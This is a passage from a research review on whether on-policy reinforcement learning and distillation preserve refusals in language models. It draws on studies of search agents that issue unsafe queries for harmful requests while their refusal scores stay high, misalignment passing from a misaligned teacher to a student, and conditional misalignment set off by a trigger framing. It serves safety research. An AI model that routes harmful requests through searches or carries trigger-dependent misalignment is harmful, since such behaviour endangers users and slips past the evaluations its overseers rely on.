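On-policy training did less damage than off-policy training to Qwen and the same damage to Phi-4, and it did not preserve refusals in either model. These are close to worst cases, though. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report each model at its most harmful epoch, after excluding models whose output had degenerated. Random harmless prompts had no such effect, and they had to search for prompts whose updates pointed in the direction that makes unsafe responses more probable. Whether refusals survive training on any other task depends on the product of two gradients, one for the training update and one for the probability of unsafe responses, and they chose prompts to make this product as unfavourable as possible.

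A separate experiment used 20 harmful training prompts, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. With the cue "Excellent", off-policy training raised compliance to 97% in Qwen and 94% in Phi-4, while on-policy training raised it to between 47% and 57%, so the sampler affected the size of the increase. The cue affected the direction of the change, since compliance stayed about the same or fell when the cue instead asked the model not to help.

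Even the gap between the two samplers could come from either the source of the text or the order of the models in the KL divergence. The on-policy loss puts the student first, while the off-policy loss puts the teacher first. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* varied source and order separately when distilling stronger models into weaker ones on science, medicine and arithmetic. Task performance was strong with the teacher first, whichever source was used, but with the student first it depended much more on the source and was better with the student's own text. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each sampler with only one order. Without the other two combinations, their results can't show whether the source or the order made Qwen's off-policy version comply more often.

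## Why on-policy reinforcement learning can still weaken safe behaviour

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to select harmless prompts carefully to make on-policy training erode refusals. Search agents are a more ordinary test, because developers train them with reinforcement learning on everyday factual questions and the models sample their own responses throughout. If on-policy sampling were enough to preserve safe behaviour, these models should be as safe after training as before.

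### Search agents trained on harmless questions

A search agent is a language model that can query a search program, read the passages it returns, and search again before answering. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The training questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions with known answers. The study used PPO to train a 7B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model, with two updates per round of sampling, so the responses were close to on-policy. It used GRPO to train Qwen models with 14B and 32B parameters.

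Yang and colleagues gave the models 299 harmful requests. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how firmly it refused and how safe the answer was, and scored the safety of each search query on the same scale. When the agents searched a local copy of Wikipedia, Qwen's refusal score rose from 91.8 before reinforcement learning to 92.5 after it, and Llama's rose from 96.2 to 97.1. With live web search, Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1. On-policy training had therefore preserved refusals well by the usual measure.

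The scores fell sharply when a response began with a search, before the model could refuse. Each cell below gives the scores for refusal, answer safety and search safety.

| Condition | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL, ordinary | 91.8 / 92.5 / – | 96.2 / 96.9 / – |
| After RL, ordinary | 92.5 / 89.5 / 72.3 | 97.1 / 96.2 / 41.3 |
| Before RL, search first | 75.3 / 74.8 / 37.0 | 79.2 / 78.1 / 22.5 |
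| After RL, search first | 71.8 / 65.4 / 22.7 | 79.3 / 70.9 / 13.5 |

When its response began with a search, the trained Qwen model scored 22.7 for search safety and the starting model scored 37.0, so reinforcement learning could account for a difference of about 14 points. The larger fall of 69%, from 72.3 to 22.7, compares the trained model with itself in two conditions and doesn't measure the effect of training. The trained and starting models' refusal scores differed by only 3.5 points, and that difference disappeared when Yang and colleagues induced the search in another way, which gave the trained model a refusal score of 76.7. The search-first scores for the starting models come from a separate experiment, so all these comparisons are approximate.

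The queries became less safe most clearly, with a smaller decline in the safety of the answers. Refusals stayed at about the starting model's level in both conditions. An early search also weakened refusals in the larger models. For example, the 32B model's refusal score fell from 96.0 to 80.8.

Yang and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models, base models and models trained with reinforcement learning, but they did not train any model with SFT. Their study therefore shows that on-policy training can make some behaviour less safe, but not whether SFT on another model's search transcripts would have done more or less damage. The study covers only search and uses a single random seed.

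### What the reward taught the agents

Yang and colleagues attribute the unsafe queries to the reward. An answer in the right format earned 1 if it was correct. If it was wrong, it earned 0.3 when the retrieved passages contained the correct answer and 0.2 when they didn't. The reward therefore favours queries that find relevant passages, whatever their subject. If the question is "Who won the 2018 presidential election in Mexico?", repeating it as a query works well. The same habit turns a harmful request into a search for harmful information. All the training questions were harmless, so on those questions the reward met Cho and colleagues' condition of being independent of safety. But that didn't determine what the model would search for when a request was harmful.

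The wording of the queries fits this account. When a search came first, the similarity between Qwen's first query and the harmful request was 0.86, compared with 0.62 under ordinary conditions. For Llama, it rose from 0.79 to 0.91. But these are again comparisons of each trained model with itself, and the starting models also wrote unsafe queries when a search came first. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened a tendency the models already had.

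Refusals and queries may change separately because they depend on different directions in the model's internal state. Yang and colleagues recorded the instruction-tuned Qwen model's state at the start of a query, with and without the early search, and took the average difference as a direction. Moving the state along this direction raised the number of safe queries from 78 to 158 out of 267. The model kept the structure of its queries but asked about matters such as the legal consequences of a crime. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one associated with refusing. Moving the state along the refusal direction also raised the safety score, but only because the model wrote refusals where the queries should have been. Llama usually refused without searching, which left too few queries to compute the same direction, but a related direction raised its safe queries from 57 to 132.

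If refusing and choosing a query are partly separate, a refusal score can stay high while the answer becomes less safe. This happened when Qwen's response opened with a short refusal and then immediately searched. The refusal score was 92.5, as it was under ordinary conditions, but answer safety fell from 89.5 to 70.9.

Yang and colleagues also changed the reward and kept the on-policy sampling. They trained with GRPO on harmless questions and subtracted a penalty for queries that began in an unsafe-looking internal state:

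$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 16\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the internal state of a frozen copy of the starting model as the query begins, and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction associated with unsafe queries, both scaled to length 1. The penalty applied to about 65% of Qwen's queries during the first 25 updates, but to fewer than 1% by update 50.

After 200 updates, Qwen's search safety in the search-first condition was 39.7, slightly above the starting model's 37.0, and Llama's was 24.8, compared with 22.5 for its starting model. The penalty brought the queries back to the starting models' level of safety, which was low in this condition. These runs were much shorter than the main ones and had a KL penalty ten times as strong, so they don't show how well the method would work over a full run. They still support the view that rewarding only task success was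 part of the problem, because the model was still writing its own responses and training only on harmless questions.

### The same reward, opposite effects

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) trained similar agents from Qwen2.5 models and tested them without forcing a search. The table gives the 7B model's percentage of harmful responses on two sets of harmful requests, then its accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set.

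| Model | Red-teaming Resistance | StrongREJECT | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no further training | 16.2 | 14.3 | 39.2 |
| Search agent before training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| PPO, reward for correct answers | 32.4 | 36.3 | 54.9 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 23.0 | 20.0 | 54.7 |
| PPO, with safety data and reward | 2.2 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| GRPO, with safety data and reward | 1.0 | 0.5 | 53.7 |

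Giving the model a search tool nearly doubled the rate of harmful responses before any training. Comparing the trained agent only with the ordinary chat model would therefore count this increase as an effect of reinforcement learning.

Training with PPO then raised the rate further, from 27.3% to 36.3% on StrongREJECT, while GRPO lowered it to 20.0%. Both algorithms used the model's own responses and rewarded correct answers, and the two agents reached almost the same accuracy, so on-policy sampling evidently doesn't determine whether a model becomes more or less harmful. The choice of algorithm may not explain the difference, because Zhan and colleagues report using a KL penalty five times as strong for GRPO, along with an extra penalty for lowering the probability of certain tokens.

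Zhan and colleagues also tested whether unsafe queries caused the harm. Blocking every query a judge considered unsafe lowered the PPO agent's rate on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 31.1%, still above the untrained agent's 27.3%. Unsafe queries therefore seem to explain only part of the increase, and the agent must have become more willing to give harmful answers for other reasons too.

The last two rows of the table show how much the outcome depends on what training rewards. Zhan and colleagues mixed about 12,000 harmful prompts into the training data and rewarded safe responses to them. Harmful responses almost disappeared, with little or no loss of accuracy on TriviaQA.

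The reward design also affected how the agent declined. When the safety reward depended only on whether the final answer was safe, the PPO agent's safe answers on StrongREJECT averaged 1.61 on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4. When the reward also covered safe queries and useful alternatives, the average rose to 2.65, and the rate of harmful responses stayed at 0.2%.

### Changing the reward but not the prompts

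The safety training in *SafeSearch* changed both the prompts and the reward. An OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), includes two runs that differed only in the reward. Both replaced 5% of an ordinary mixture of reinforcement-learning data with conversations that called for traits such as honesty, caution and fairness. One run rewarded those traits, while the other rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions.

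Both runs were compared with a baseline that received the same amount of compute and only the ordinary data. Rewarding the traits significantly improved scores on 7 of 10 tests of alignment and health advice, whereas rewarding helpfulness did so on none. The prompts alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

The model trained with the trait reward also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% of prompts in the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday chat prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues compare these figures only with the baseline, so the effect of the reward can't be separated from that of the conversations. Even so, refusal rates changed after reinforcement learning that added only a small amount of new data.

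### A misaligned teacher and the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's scores replace the reward, and they can also teach a student to behave badly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) started with safe models of 7B to 14B parameters. They trained one copy on bad advice or other narrowly harmful responses, which made it give harmful answers in unrelated settings too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This copy then taught a student that started as the original safe model and trained on harmless prompts.

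On-policy sampling did not protect the student from the teacher's misalignment, which passed to the student even when it wrote all the responses and the teacher only scored their tokens. The effect was stronger than with off-policy SFT on the teacher's text, and about as strong as with off-policy distillation, where the student matched the teacher's full probabilities on that text.

A short calculation suggests how harmless text can carry a harmful change. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting model's, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be the student's average first update. If the difference is small, then

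$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta} \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}\big)^2\Big].$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the update never points away from the change that made the teacher misaligned, whatever the student writes. The student's text affects only the size of the product. This agrees with another result from Askin and colleagues, who kept the teacher fixed and varied the text. The text affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined the kinds of task where the misalignment was strongest. Distillation from an aligned teacher restored alignment.

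The argument depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point, and it doesn't apply to GRPO on arithmetic, where no teacher supplies a direction. It does show that developers who use on-policy distillation need to check the teacher as well as the text.

### When the model's own answers are harmful

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a model's own responses protects it when those responses contain bad behaviour. They used SFT to train GPT-4.1 on about 5,000 security questions answered with bad advice, which either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-32B had written. The prompts in one version of the data included an explanation that the bad advice was for teaching purposes, while those in the other contained only the question. The researchers also repeated the experiment training Qwen3-32B instead, and ran a related one with insecure code.

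The test consisted of eight open questions unrelated to security. A judge marked an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly against human values. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers in the standard test, then the percentage when the question came with a trigger, a framing that resembled the educational training prompts.

| Trained model and data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
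|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, advice for teaching | 0 / 11.6 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1, plain bad advice | 56.3 / 67.8 | 76.8 / 65.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, advice for teaching | 0.4 / 3.3 | 0.1 / 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain bad advice | 51.4 / 57.8 | 46.4 / 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1, plain insecure code | 57.7 / 64.1 | 28.7 / 44.5 |

Training on GPT-4.1's own answers removed the misalignment that the trigger otherwise revealed when the prompts used the educational framing. With plain bad advice, it made misalignment in the standard test worse, at 76.8% against 56.3%. With insecure code, it reduced misalignment, but more than a quarter of the answers were still misaligned. Training on a model's own answers therefore had no consistent effect when those answers were harmful and the prompt gave no good reason for them.

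Text that a model wrote may not be what it would normally write in response to the training prompt. In one of the insecure-code experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote the code when the prompt said that the vulnerabilities were for teaching. The plain version of the data then paired similar code with prompts that didn't mention teaching, and GPT-4.1 would seldom write such code in response to those prompts.

Filtering has a similar effect. By Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma, if a filter keeps a share $p(S)$ of a model's responses, the distribution of the kept responses is $-\ln p(S)$ nats from the model. Suppose a filter keeps only bad advice, and 80% of the model's answers pass when the prompt asks for a bad example but only 1% pass when it asks for help. The kept answers are then 0.22 nats from the model in the first case and 4.6 nats in the second, although the same model wrote all of them.

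In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues varied this distance directly. They collected deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions from five models and sorted the answers by their probability under the model being trained. The training prompts presented the wrong answers as a game, and the test questions repeated that instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable set and 8.7% after training on the second least probable. When the training prompts didn't explain the wrong answers, the rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% for every set. Training on more probable answers therefore limited misalignment only when the prompts also gave a harmless reason for the wrong answers.

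All these runs used SFT on responses written before training, and Dubiński and colleagues say they did not test reinforcement learning. They also measured harmful answers to innocent questions. A model could give more of these answers and still refuse the same harmful requests, or it could refuse fewer harmful requests without giving more of these answers. The results therefore show only that training on a model's own text can spread bad behaviour.

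### When the reward counts refusals as failures

In the search-agent experiments that rewarded only correct answers, training included no harmful requests, so it never penalised refusing one. Tasks such as the computer-security questions conflict directly with safety training, because the checker marks refusals as wrong. Safety training can still give some protection there if the model writes its own responses, and a small calculation shows how much.

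If the model refuses such a request 99% of the time and GRPO samples five responses, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one complies. If exactly one does and earns the reward, it gets an advantage of 2, and each of the four refusals gets −0.5. Over 12,000 such requests, nearly 600 groups would contain a compliant response. If the model instead refused 99.99% of the time, only about six would. SFT on another model's answers would supply a compliant response to all 12,000 requests.

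The protection from on-policy sampling depends on how firmly the model refuses at the start of training. It weakens as training succeeds, because each update that favours a compliant response makes the model more likely to produce another. On-policy sampling alone would only delay the loss of refusals. A developer can avoid the conflict between reward and refusal by changing the reward, for instance by giving appropriate refusals full marks.

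With arithmetic, this buffer has nothing to act on, because the model's samples contain neither refusals nor harmful answers for the reward to favour.
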